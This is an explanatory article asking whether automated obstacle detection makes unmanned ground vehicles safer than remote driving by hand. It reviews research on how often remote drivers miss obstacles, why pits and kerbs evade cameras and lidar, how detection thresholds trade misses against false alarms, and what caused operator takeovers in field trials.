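# Does automated obstacle detection make unmanned ground vehicles safer than remote driving by hand?

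## What is being compared, and what would count as safer

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A remote operator drives it, its own software does, or the two share the work. UGVs range from robots that one soldier can carry to the driverless haul trucks of open-pit mines. Armies tried unmanned vehicles for breaching minefields as early as the Second World War, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). Bomb disposal is probably the best-known use today. *Research on Developing an Outdoor Location System Based on the Ultra-Wideband Technology* adds firefighting, border patrol and the evacuation of wounded soldiers. Rescue teams also send UGVs into disaster areas ahead of people. UGVs have become routine in Ukraine, where UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions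 a Month* reports more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026.

Most of these uses exist to keep a person out of danger. The vehicle must still arrive without hitting a rock or dropping into a ditch, and its remote driver sees the ground only through cameras. Automated obstacle detection uses sensors and software on the vehicle to flag things in its path, which should help. Whether it does depends on who was driving before, what the vehicle does when it detects an obstacle, and what counts as harm.

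### Three ways to drive

In manual teleoperation, a remote operator steers and brakes continuously from camera images, with no automated help in finding obstacles. Terms vary between sources. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary from the US standards institute, uses "remote control" only for an operator who watches the vehicle directly. Its "teleoperation" is broader than manual teleoperation because it also covers an operator who keeps setting short-range goals instead of steering.

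In assisted teleoperation, a person drives, but the vehicle warns the operator, slows, stops or corrects the steering near detected obstacles. For road vehicles, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, mention software that blocks steering commands likely to cause a collision and a speed limit based on the distance to surrounding objects. By their definition, this is still remote driving because the operator's commands go to the vehicle's controllers and actuators.

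In supervised autonomy, the vehicle drives itself while a person watches and can take over. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, on a route the troops had scanned beforehand. The crew could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of driving. Such a map shows only the obstacles present when the route was scanned. A tree that falls the next morning is an unexpected event, which means a hazard in the path that neither the route plan nor the operator anticipated.

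An intervention is any moment when the operator takes control from the software or overrides it. Interventions can cause collisions. For example, Shi and colleagues describe a remote assistant who tells a vehicle that an area is drivable even though the software has detected an object there. The software may then ignore the object, so Shi and colleagues require the assistant to keep watching.

Autonomy also makes a vehicle depend more on machine perception and less on communications, but people are still involved. The National Research Council committee rated how much each class of vehicle depends on each technology, from 0 to 5. Teleoperated vehicles got a 2 for the machine perception needed to travel from A to B, and a 5 for both human–robot interaction and communications. Vehicles that carry their autonomy on board got a 5 for perception, a 3 for communications, and a 4 for human–robot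 interaction.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

Obstacle avoidance involves several abilities. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, uses four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Detecting, deciding and acting are enough to describe what a vehicle does when there is a log in front of it.

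According to the National Research Council, detection involves determining whether something is there, where it is, how large it is, and what it is. A system can do well on the first three and fail on the last. For example, software that judges objects by shape alone may mistake a clump of grass for a rock and make a vehicle swerve around every clump in an open field.

Deciding means choosing whether to stop, slow down, steer around the obstacle or drive on. If the software cannot tell whether the vehicle fits between two obstacles, it may also move the vehicle to get another view. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale for how much of this choice the computer makes. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto an action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

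A detector can act on an obstacle only if it can control the brakes or the steering. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a safety monitor, independent of the vehicle's other systems, that can slow or stop the vehicle when it breaks a safety rule. An equally good detector might only turn on a warning light on the operator's screen. The warning then has to cross the radio link, the operator has to notice it, and the braking command has to travel back. An on-board stop avoids the latency of both trips over the link.

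*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a human version of the problem in a simulated border-fence patrol, where one operator watched for hazards and another drove. The observer detected hazards well enough but could not brake. The vehicle stopped late because the observer first had to tell the driver about each hazard.

| Arrangement | Finds the obstacle | Chooses the response | Brakes or steers |
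|---|---|---|---|
| Manual teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Assisted teleoperation | Operator and detector | Operator, or software if it has authority to override | Operator, or vehicle during an override |
| Supervised autonomy | Detector, with the operator watching | Software, unless the operator intervenes | Vehicle, unless the operator intervenes |

### Obstacles in the path and objects of interest

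NIST defines an obstacle as anything physical that opposes or deters the vehicle's passage, including a marked area. What counts as an obstacle depends on the vehicle, since a truck can drive over a kerb that stops a small robot. A target or object of interest is something the mission requires the operator to find, such as a person, a weapon or a hole in a fence, and it usually lies off the path.

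Porat and colleagues scored missed obstacles and missed fence hazards separately, which too few studies do. Their vehicle moved at 7 km/h and met about 100 obstacles, fence hazards and vehicle faults in an hour. When one person both drove and kept watch, they missed 6 percent of the obstacles and 5 percent of the fence hazards. These rates are close, and come from only three operators, but the consequences differed. The vehicle kept moving after a missed fence hazard, whereas the missed obstacles, all of them pits, stopped it. Pits, ditches and drops are called negative obstacles, meaning hazards below ground level.

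Many of the experiments cited in writing on UGVs measure only how well people find targets, or something even less related to driving. In one that Chen and colleagues describe, participants monitored video from an aircraft and a ground vehicle, and steered the ground vehicle only to get it around an obstacle. The reported result concerns how often they noticed that a target's icon had moved on a map. Researchers can learn something about attention from such experiments, but they cannot derive a collision rate, because the vehicle's speed limits how long an operator has to respond to an obstacle but not how long they have to notice an icon. An aid that helps a soldier find targets could even make the driving worse if it draws the soldier's eyes away from the track.

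### Errors, workload and awareness

A miss is a real obstacle that the detector does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag raised when there is no real obstacle. Misses can be stated as a share of all real obstacles, but nobody can count the occasions when no obstacle was there, so engineers tend to state false alarms per hour or per kilometre. For example, the National Research Council quotes one false alarm per eight hours of driving for a system that warned drivers when they drifted out of lane. A designer can usually reduce misses by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this increases false alarms.

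The two errors affect the operator through different habits. Reliance is trusting that the way is clear when the system gives no alarm, and compliance is acting on an alarm when it gives one. An operator may do a lot of one and little of the other.

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the tasks demand. Researchers measure it with a second task, with bodily signals or, most often, by asking. The usual questionnaire is the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. The operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, normally from 0 to 100. The six scales form fifteen pairs, and from each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of picks becomes the weight:

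score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where r is a rating and w its weight. An operator who rates mental demand at 80 and picks it all five times it appears gets 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, from that scale alone.

The index measures how much workload people felt, so a lower score does not prove that driving was safer. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators reported less workload but performed worse when the automation acted unless they vetoed it.

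Situation awareness is knowing what is around the vehicle (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what will happen next (projection). Chen and colleagues take these three levels from the psychologist Mica Endsley. For example, an operator may see a dark band across the track, recognise it as a ditch and not a shadow, and realise that the front wheels will reach it in three seconds. An operator who fails at any of these levels can drive the vehicle into the ditch.

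### What "safer" can mean

The most direct measure of safety is collisions per kilometre. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), a field study of remote driving with full-scale vehicles, counted collisions with obstacles on a fixed course and recorded lap time separately. This design is sound when the course is difficult enough to produce collisions.

Often there are no collisions to count. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), a user study with a four-legged robot, participants completed 50 trials without a collision. If the trials were independent, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true collision rate of nearly 6 percent per trial. The researchers instead compared clearance, the smallest distance between robot and obstacle. The closest approach was 0.25 m with assistance and 0.16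 m without. But they also report an error of 1.7 degrees in the robot's estimated heading, which can shift the estimated position of an obstacle 5 m away by about 0.15 m, more than the difference in clearance. They found no statistically significant gain in safety. Nine of the ten participants still preferred the assistance for long shifts, but this is evidence about comfort rather than safety.

The most important measure of safety is how many people are hurt. A UGV has no driver on board, so the people at risk are bystanders, soldiers or workers near the vehicle, and anyone who has to go out and recover it. A collision count that weights pedestrians and logs equally can fall while the danger to people grows.

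Vehicle losses are easier to count, at least in principle. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally, which was lower, at 3,213 on 23 November, although it goes back to 2022. Even an exact total would not show whether obstacle detection makes UGVs safer, because these are losses to attack, so loss figures need to be separated by cause. The article also reports Ukraine's claim that the losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. If a UGV gets stuck in a ditch, someone may likewise be injured making the supply run in its place.

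These measures can also conflict. A vehicle that creeps along hits fewer rocks and spends longer under enemy drones.

### Why speed and distance must be equal

The expected number of collisions on a drive is roughly the distance, times the obstacles per kilometre, times the chance of hitting each one. Distance matters because a vehicle that halts at every false alarm and never finishes the route will have fewer collisions simply by driving less.

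Speed affects the chance of hitting each obstacle because a faster vehicle needs more distance to stop. If a vehicle starts braking one second after an obstacle comes into view, and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.4 m to stop from 7 km/h, the speed in the border-fence study, and about 44 m from 55 km/h. A detector with a range of 20 m would therefore give the vehicle ample room to stop at the lower speed but not enough at the higher one.

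Comparing assisted and manual driving at different speeds can make obstacle detection look more or less effective than it is. If assistance makes the vehicle slower, some or all of the safety gain may come from the lower speed, which a manual driver could match without a detector. If it makes operators confident enough to drive faster, the extra speed may cancel out the safety gain, so collisions don't fall even though the detector works.

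*Guidance Point Generation-Based Cooperative UGV Teleoperation in Unstructured Environment* shows how a field trial can control for part of this. The trial compared manual and cooperative control on the same three closed routes in a semi-desert region of China, with four operators driving. The routes were 4.96, 2.4 and 3.4 km long, with speed limits of 55, 55 and 40 km/h. Using the same routes keeps the distance equal, but a speed limit only sets the maximum, so average speed still has to be reported with the safety result. Drivers also learn where the obstacles are over repeated laps, so experimenters need to vary the order in which people try each mode.

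### The argument in four premises

The case for automated detection rests on four claims:

1. Remote drivers miss obstacles.
2. A detector catches enough of the obstacles they miss.
3. Its catches lead to a stop, or a turn, in time.
4. The operator still covers what the detector misses.

Drivers working through a camera and a delayed link almost certainly miss some obstacles. The number they miss limits how much a detector can help.

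How much a detector improves safety depends on whether it finds the obstacles that the operator misses. Sensors have blind spots too, and these may overlap with the operator's. A detector that finds 95 percent of all obstacles adds very little if the remaining 5 percent are pits and the operator also fails to see pits.

Whether the vehicle stops in time after an obstacle is detected depends on detection range, speed and who controls the brakes. A detector that only warns makes this harder, since the operator must notice the warning, believe it and respond. Letting the software brake solves much of that problem, and supervised autonomy removes the operator from routine driving altogether. But the less the operator has to do, the less safely we can assume they are still watching the track, so a design that strengthens the third premise may weaken the fourth.

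The premises also differ in what happens if they are false. If drivers already miss almost nothing, or the detector finds only what they have already seen, or it detects obstacles too late, the vehicle is about as safe as it would be without the detector. If the driver has stopped looking, the vehicle can hit things that an unaided driver would have avoided.

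## What a remote driver sees and misses

Two experiments measured how many obstacles people miss when they work through a camera without automated detection. People missed 3 to 6 percent in one and 25 percent in the other. Both results support the first premise, but a detector could improve on people far less in the first experiment than in the second. The figures differ because the experiments had different participants, cameras and definitions of a miss.

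### How a camera link hides obstacles

A driver in the vehicle can turn their head, but a remote driver often sees only what a fixed camera points at. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) compares this to looking through a soda straw. *Vision System Testing for Teleoperated Vehicles* (McGovern and Miller, 1989) describes a remotely driven Jeep at Sandia National Laboratories whose cameras had a horizontal view of about 42 degrees. At 5 m ahead, that covers a strip less than 4 m wide. On a bend, an obstacle around the corner stays out of view until the vehicle has turned towards it. A wider view seems to help. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* (Malone and Brünken, 2021) cites simulator research in which drivers with three monitors slowed for potential hazards earlier than drivers with one.

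A single camera also gives a flat picture, without the small difference between the two eyes' views that helps people judge depth. McGovern and Miller showed 38 people video of the Jeep approaching a pair of columns and stopping two to eight vehicle lengths away. The viewers overestimated the distance in 58 percent of their answers and got it right in 21 percent. When the columns stood 5 feet apart, too close for the Jeep to pass, the viewers answered about half the time that it would fit. A driver who makes these mistakes will steer away too late or try to squeeze through. People may not always err in this direction. *Monoscopic vs. Stereoscopic Views and Display Types in the Teleoperation* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites later work by McGovern in which operators underestimated distances.

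Pits are especially hard to see, partly because of geometry. From a camera at height h, an object of height a at distance d takes up an angle of roughly a/d, while a pit that extends a length w along the track takes up only about hw/d². If the camera is 2 m above the ground, a log 30 cm high and 20 m away fills about 0.85 degrees, and a pit 1 m long at the same distance fills about 0.27 degrees. At 40 m, the log looks half as tall, but the pit looks only a quarter as tall. The pit also has no outline against the background, so until the vehicle is close, the driver sees a thin band that could be a shadow. In *Perceptual training with cues for hazard detection in off-road driving*, Merritt and CuQlock-Knopp (1991) concluded from a preliminary study that operators using flat video off-road will fail to perceive many significant terrain hazards.

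Remote drivers also usually can't hear the vehicle or feel it move. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) gives the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed as examples of things that drivers normally feel. Many participants in the Sandia test wanted sound, including tyre noise and the clunk of a rock under the vehicle, and five suggested motion or force feedback. People interviewed for *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, a study of remotely driven trucks, made similar requests. These cues often arrive too late to prevent the first bump, but they tell a driver that the ground has become rough or that a wheel has begun to drop. Without them, the driver has to work this out from a tilting video image.

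The vehicle also has to compress the video to fit the radio link. Compression tends to remove fine, low-contrast detail, which may be nearly all that makes the edge of a shallow ditch visible in dry grass. If the link weakens, the picture can become coarser or freeze while the vehicle is still moving.

Network delay leaves a remote driver less time to react to an obstacle. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a delay on a real wireless network of about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 100 milliseconds back. A braking command therefore reaches the vehicle at least 0.4 seconds after an obstacle comes into the camera's view, not counting the driver's reaction time. In 0.4 seconds, a vehicle travels about 0.8 m at 7 km/h and about 6 m at 55 km/h. Delays vary a good deal between networks. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025),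 in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, used 150 milliseconds to represent a moderate delay on 4G and 5G.

Delay also makes people drive worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route while the delay on their commands varied from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern that the researchers associate with higher workload. The experiment shows that delay makes it harder for people to steer accurately once they have seen an obstacle, and that they slow down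 to compensate. It did not measure whether delay makes them overlook obstacles.

### How many obstacles people miss

Porat and colleagues found the lower miss rates, in a simulated border-fence patrol. The operators were reserve soldiers from an elite engineering unit who had two to six years' experience with remote ground robots. Six worked in pairs, one driving and one observing. Three others each did both jobs alone, and these three later watched the cameras of five vehicles without driving.

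| Arrangement | Obstacles missed | Mean time to identify an obstacle | Fence hazards missed | Mean time to identify a fence hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drives, one observes (six operators) | 3% | 4 s | 2% | 3 s |
| One person does both (three operators) | 6% | 7 s | 5% | 9 s |
| One person observes five vehicles (same three) | 4% | 5 s | 3% | 4.5 s |

Operators who both steered and searched for obstacles missed twice as many as the pairs did and took almost twice as long to identify the rest. They did much better when they watched five vehicles and drove none. Porat and colleagues attribute the difference to having to switch between steering and searching, and the figures fit that explanation. But the samples are tiny, and the researchers report no significance tests for these results. If a third of the 100 or so events in each hour were obstacles, the difference between missing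 3 percent and 6 percent of them is about one more missed obstacle per hour of driving.

Every missed obstacle was a pit, so a detector that recognised only objects above ground would have prevented none of these misses, although it might have flagged some obstacles sooner.

The conditions of the patrol make it hard to apply the rates elsewhere. At 7 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 m in the 7 seconds that a lone operator needed to identify an obstacle. At 55 km/h it would travel 107 m, so it would hit many of the obstacles that the soldiers identified in time. The operators also dealt with an event every 36 seconds on average, far more often than in normal use. This may have raised the miss rate by overloading them, but it may also have lowered the rate by keeping them on the lookout for the next pit. An operator on a route with one pit a month might be less busy but more likely to drive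 into it.

The 25 percent figure comes from the Sandia test. McGovern and Miller set obstacles such as petrol cans, railway sleepers, rocks and ditches along a two-mile course over dirt roads and open desert. Half of the 36 participants drove the Jeep remotely, and half watched video recorded on the same course. Both groups pressed one key when they noticed an obstacle and another when they could identify it. On average, they detected 75 percent of the 35 obstacles in the analysis, missed the other 25 percent, and correctly identified 63 percent. They also reported about five things per session that the researchers did not count as obstacles.

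People noticed obstacles at an average distance of 57 feet, or about 17 m. The distance ranged from 5 m for a pile of rocks to 59 m for a ten-foot cactus. At 8 km/h, roughly the speed of the Jeep, a driver has almost 8 seconds before reaching an obstacle 17 m away. At 55 km/h, the driver has little more than one second, which is not enough time to stop.

A trained operator with modern equipment would probably miss fewer than 25 percent of obstacles. That rate came from ordinary drivers watching a picture with a resolution of only about 250 lines. They were also supposed to press a key for anything inside a marked path 24 feet wide, even if the Jeep would pass safely beside it, so some of the objects they missed posed no immediate danger. In most remote driving, the miss rate is probably higher than the 3 percent that Porat and colleagues found for pairs of specialists at walking-to-jogging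 speed.

The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on whether driving makes people miss more. In the Sandia test, drivers detected about as many obstacles as people who only watched. But both groups also had to press a button whenever a gauge went out of range. The watchers responded to the gauges about 19 times per session, and the drivers less than once. The drivers seem to have kept up their search for obstacles by ignoring the gauges. The soldiers on the fence patrol had less freedom to do this, since finding hazards on the fence was their mission.

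*The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a second person reduces collisions, as would be expected if divided attention is the problem. The University of Toronto study used 24 students and a simulated vehicle. Eight students worked alone, and the other 16 formed pairs in which one drove while the other operated the sensors and gave directions. They searched a tunnel network for a gas source and a cluttered school for three radiation sources. The pairs finished both missions faster, but the number of collisions did not differ significantly. Collisions ranged from 0 to 7, with an average of 1.7.

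With only eight single operators and eight pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also counted only collisions obvious enough to disturb the video, and they mention an earlier simulation in which pairs did less collision damage than individuals. Still, Matheson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their result: operators may keep collisions at a low level they accept and use any extra capacity to finish sooner. The soldiers on the fence patrol could not finish sooner if the vehicle moved at 7 km/h whoever was driving, so the benefit of a second person could appear only as fewer misses and quicker identification.

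### How far better displays improve the baseline

Several attempts to give drivers a better picture have had the same outcome as adding a second person in Toronto. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) compared a camera on the roof with one at the driver's eye height. The 148 participants completed most tasks faster with the roof camera and found the driving less frustrating, but they did not collide less often. At Sandia, people noticed obstacles about 9 feet sooner with colour video than with black and white, but still missed about as many.

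In the field study *Revisiting Direct Control*, 18 participants drove a car-sized vehicle around a paved course of about 40 m by 10 m, once with each of three displays. One showed camera images, one showed a bird's-eye view built from lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and one combined the two. Participants rated the combined display 78 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65 for the cameras alone. With it, they also stopped closer to a marked line, 27 cm away on average instead of 45 cm.

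However, the drivers averaged 1.65 collisions per lap with the combined display, 1.53 with cameras and 1.88 with lidar alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the collision counts do not support the researchers' conclusion that the combined view "maximizes safety margins". The researchers also removed outliers before calculating the averages, which could hide the unusually bad laps that matter for safety. The combined display may still help on rougher ground, but this test could not show that because the course was paved and had no pits.

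Other displays did reduce collisions. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, eight people drove a small robot through a maze of fixed and moving obstacles, using an ordinary monitor and three displays in a virtual-reality headset. They had fewer collisions with a stereoscopic headset display, which sends a separate image to each eye, than with the monitor. The advantage was clearest at a rotating box, whose distance from the robot kept changing. But they also had fewer collisions overall with a flat image fixed in place inside the headset, so stereo vision cannot explain the whole gain. The headset blocked out the room, which may have helped people concentrate. In a second experiment with eight new participants, a stereoscopic image that stayed still worked better than one that moved with the driver's head.

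Stereo vision also helps with drop-offs, the type of hazard that is hardest to see in a flat picture. In *Perception of terrain drop-offs as a function of L-R viewpoint separation*, CuQlock-Knopp, Kregel and colleagues (2005) showed 32 people 80 video clips of a vehicle approaching a drop-off. The viewers pressed a brake pedal as soon as they saw the drop-off, and they reacted significantly earlier in stereo than with a flat picture. Placing the two cameras two or three times as far apart as human eyes, which exaggerates depth, brought no further improvement. The viewers knew that every clip ended in a drop-off, so the experiment measures how early people can see one but gives little evidence of how often they would miss one they did not expect.

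Nielsen and colleagues got the largest improvements by putting the video inside a three-dimensional map that the robot built as it moved. The driver saw the robot from above and behind, along with the walls and obstacles around it. The comparison display showed the same video and map in separate windows. In one simulation, 30 people used each display, with no software to prevent collisions. Those who finished with the three-dimensional display averaged 5.1 collisions, compared with 14.9 for those who finished with separate windows, and were 34 percent faster. The real gain may be larger, because more people failed to finish with the separate windows (57 percent, often because they got stuck against a wall) than with the three-dimensional display (30 percent).

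The robot in this simulation had flat ground and a map built from perfect information about its surroundings, advantages that a field robot lacks. The three-dimensional display also helped less as latency increased. In another simulated maze, 18 volunteers had 84 percent fewer collisions with it when there was no delay, 65 percent fewer with a half-second delay, and 27 percent fewer with a one-second delay. In the tests with physical robots, software restrained the robot near obstacles with both displays, so those tests did not measure what an unassisted driver would gain.

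The simulated results are still large enough to matter for any trial of automated detection. If one group of drivers had a three-dimensional map and automatic braking, and the other had only a plain video window, the first group might have a third as many collisions even if the brakes never engaged. A trial that measures what the detector adds needs to give both groups the same cameras, map, latency and training, and should give the drivers without a detector the best display that is practical for the job. *Hyperstereo algorithms for the perception of terrain drop-offs* (Mohananchettiar, Cevher and colleagues, 2007) came closer to this than most studies by comparing software with people watching the same clips in stereo. The software detected drop-offs 12 m farther away on average.

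## How automated detection works and what it misses

Detectors can help a remote driver find large objects that stand above the ground, at short range and in clear air. They do much worse with pits, small rocks, kerbs seen from above and anything hidden by dust or bushes. Every obstacle that the soldiers missed on the simulated fence patrol was a pit, so a detector can easily miss the same obstacles as its operator. The second premise, that a detector catches enough of the obstacles drivers miss, is therefore sound for some hazards but doubtful for others.

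### From sensor readings to a flag

Detection usually starts with measuring distances. A lidar times the return of each laser pulse, and the time and direction give a point in space. With a stereo camera, software finds the same spot in two images and calculates its distance from how far the spot shifts between them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that a stereo camera's error grows with the square of the distance, while a lidar's grows only in proportion to it. Radar waves pass through dust but give a coarse picture. *Ambient Awareness for Agricultural Robotic Vehicles* (Reina, Milella and colleagues, 2016) puts the range of stereo at 15 to 30 m, lidar at 30 to 40 m and radar at 100 to 150 m. Lidar has improved a lot since then, and the one on the tracked UGV in *STONE Dataset* (2026) has a maximum range of 200 m.

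The software then builds a model of the ground from these points. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (Hines, Stepanas and colleagues, 2020) describes software that divides the space around a robot into 10 cm cubes and marks each one as occupied, free or unobserved. In each column of cubes, the software looks for an occupied cube with enough room above it for the robot. The heights of these cubes form a height map.

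Next, the software has to judge which parts of the map the vehicle can drive over. In *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP*, Miller, Cladera and colleagues (2024) judged this by slope, working directly on the lidar points without a grid. Their software divides the height difference between nearby points by the horizontal distance between them, after allowing for sensor noise, and flags any point where the result exceeds a limit. It then adds a safety margin around the flagged points. For each direction, it outputs how far the robot can safely travel and whether that distance ends at an obstacle or where the data runs out.

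A single height or depth limit can't suit every vehicle or every kind of obstacle. *Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes work to adapt road-driving software to a large dump truck. It notes that a vehicle may be able to cross a rut 30 cm deep but should avoid a rock 30 cm high. The right limit also depends on speed. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a test vehicle sped up and jumped across a ditch, but went around it when the researchers set the planner to treat the vehicle as slow.

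Some detectors use learned classification instead of geometry. Developers train them on labelled examples to find the same types of object in new data. A standard model in the software that Otsuki and colleagues started from recognises cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, but not rocks or heaps of earth. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch such objects by flagging any part of an image that doesn't look like part of a normal road scene.

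### Choosing a threshold

Whatever the method, someone has to decide how high, steep or unusual something must be before the software flags it. Otsuki and colleagues found that their ground filter flagged uneven ground as obstacles under one group of settings and classified small rocks as ground under another.

A simple example shows why. Suppose bumps and sensor noise make the measured height of clear ground vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the measured height of a 20 cm rock varies by the same amount. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold has these effects:

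| Threshold | Patches of clear ground wrongly flagged | 20 cm rocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 15 cm | 0.1% | 16% |

A vehicle that checks 1,000 clear patches gets about 23 false alarms at the lower threshold and about one at the higher threshold. However, it misses seven times as many rocks at the higher threshold. Few vehicles could complete a route at the lower threshold, and an operator might start ignoring the alarms.

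A better model of the ground can reduce both errors. In *LOGOS*, Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026) fit many small overlapping patches to the lidar points, discard any that do not join smoothly with their neighbours, and measure how far each point lies above or below the resulting surface. On bumpy ground in a mine, their method scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a method that fitted one flat plane scored 0.23. But they still needed a threshold, which they set at 5 cm for city roads and 15 cm for the mine, so in the mine their detector classifies a 10 cm rock as road.

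Small errors in sensor alignment can use up most of this allowance. If a lidar points half a degree lower or higher than the software assumes, the ground 20 m ahead appears about 17 cm too high or too low. According to Otsuki and colleagues, crews often take large construction vehicles apart for transport and remove or reposition the sensors, and the site may have no flat ground for recalibrating the sensors.

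### Why ditches are harder than rocks

The geometry that hides pits from a camera also affects lidar, because lidar measures the ground only where its beams land. By the same formulas as for a camera, a rock 30 cm high and 20 m away spans about 0.86 degrees, while a ditch 1 m wide at that distance spans only about 0.2 degrees if the sensor is 1.5 m above the ground.

If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, about two of them hit the rock. One beam hits the ditch roughly half the time, and otherwise none do. Even one hit is weak evidence of a ditch, since a single odd point may be noise.

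If the software needs two beams on an obstacle before flagging it, it can flag the rock from about 21 m away and the ditch from about 10 m. With the delay and braking from the earlier stopping example, a vehicle could stop in time for the rock at speeds up to about 35 km/h, but for the ditch only up to about 21 km/h.

A finer lidar helps less with ditches than with rocks. The lidar in *STONE Dataset* has beams 0.125 degrees apart. By the same calculation, it could put two beams on the rock from about 69 m, more than three times as far, but on the ditch from only about 19 m. Mounting the sensor higher makes the ditch fill a larger angle but also enlarges the blind area next to the vehicle. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *MR-LiDAR* that raising a 128-beam lidar from 1.5 m to 2.5 m increases the radius of that area from 3.2 m to 5.4 m.

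Hines and colleagues say that a vehicle moving at any appreciable speed often detects a negative obstacle, such as a pit or drop-off, too late to stop. But a detector that is poor at finding pits can still do better than the vehicle's operator, as the software tested by Mohananchettiar and colleagues did with drop-offs.

### Other typical failures

Most sensors have trouble with low objects. The *Safety* page from Clearpath Robotics, a UGV manufacturer, tells users to remove low obstacles from the route beforehand. The company also warns that its outdoor navigation software cannot detect negative obstacles, so the vehicle may drive off stairs or a cliff. Radar is worse with small objects. It can overlook rocks, baskets or even children, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026).

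Tall grass causes false alarms, but software set to ignore grass may also miss a rock or a person in it. Miller and colleagues note that mud or sand, by contrast, may look smooth but trap the vehicle.

Overhangs cause errors in a height map that stores only one surface per column. The software may treat the underside of a lorry as a wall, or treat the ground beneath the lorry as open road without checking that the unmanned vehicle fits. Glass can be nearly invisible to lidar because most of the light passes through it or reflects away from the sensor.

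Dust can produce both false alarms and misses. A dense cloud close to the vehicle may return more light than the ground behind it, so Otsuki and colleagues set their lidar to keep the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest. They also deleted weak echoes from above the ground, because dust usually reflects little light. Cones and a mannequin behind a dust cloud still gave strong echoes in their test. A dark, muddy rock might return only a weak echo, and the filter would then delete it. Rain, snow and fog can also hide obstacles, and Clearpath Robotics warns that its obstacle avoidance may not work properly in these conditions.

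Detection software gets much less data about objects that are partly hidden. Cui and colleagues drove a car behind a parked one and counted how many fewer lidar points landed on the moving car than in an unobstructed run. While the car was partly hidden, the median loss was 78 percent with a 128-beam lidar and 90 percent with a 32-beam one. A person is much smaller than a car, so someone stepping out from behind a vehicle probably produces even fewer points until the last moment.

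Learned detectors also do worse on objects unlike their training data. *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (Ruetz, Lawrance and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned judgements of terrain often get worse when conditions change quickly or something new appears. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal road crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Bansal and colleagues argue that a safety system should not depend on classification, because a vehicle can avoid an obstacle without identifying it.

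### What made people take over in the SPOMP trials

The SPOMP trials show which of these failures matter in practice, at least for small robots in built-up places. Three robots drove about 18 km autonomously in four experiments, at a former factory with roadworks and at a more rural site. A safety driver followed each robot and took control to prevent collisions. Excluding takeovers for moving obstacles and speed bumps, which Miller and colleagues had not designed the system to handle, people drove the robots for 12 percent of the time in the first experiment and for 1 to 3 percent in the other three.

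They estimate that each robot typically had around five remaining takeovers per experiment, which would be about 60 in total, or one every 300 m. The true number may be higher, because the first experiment, which started beside a car park full of kerbs, had many more takeovers than the others.

Kerbs were the most common cause, especially when a robot approached the drop from the pavement. Several lidar beams can hit a kerb's vertical face from the road, but from the pavement the edge hides both the face and the strip of road below it. The last point before the edge and the first point beyond it lie on almost the same line of sight, so the drop looks like a slope no steeper than that line. For a lidar 0.5 m above the ground and 3 m from the edge, the line slopes down only about 9 degrees. At 1 m it slopes down about 27 degrees, but by then the robot has little room to stop.

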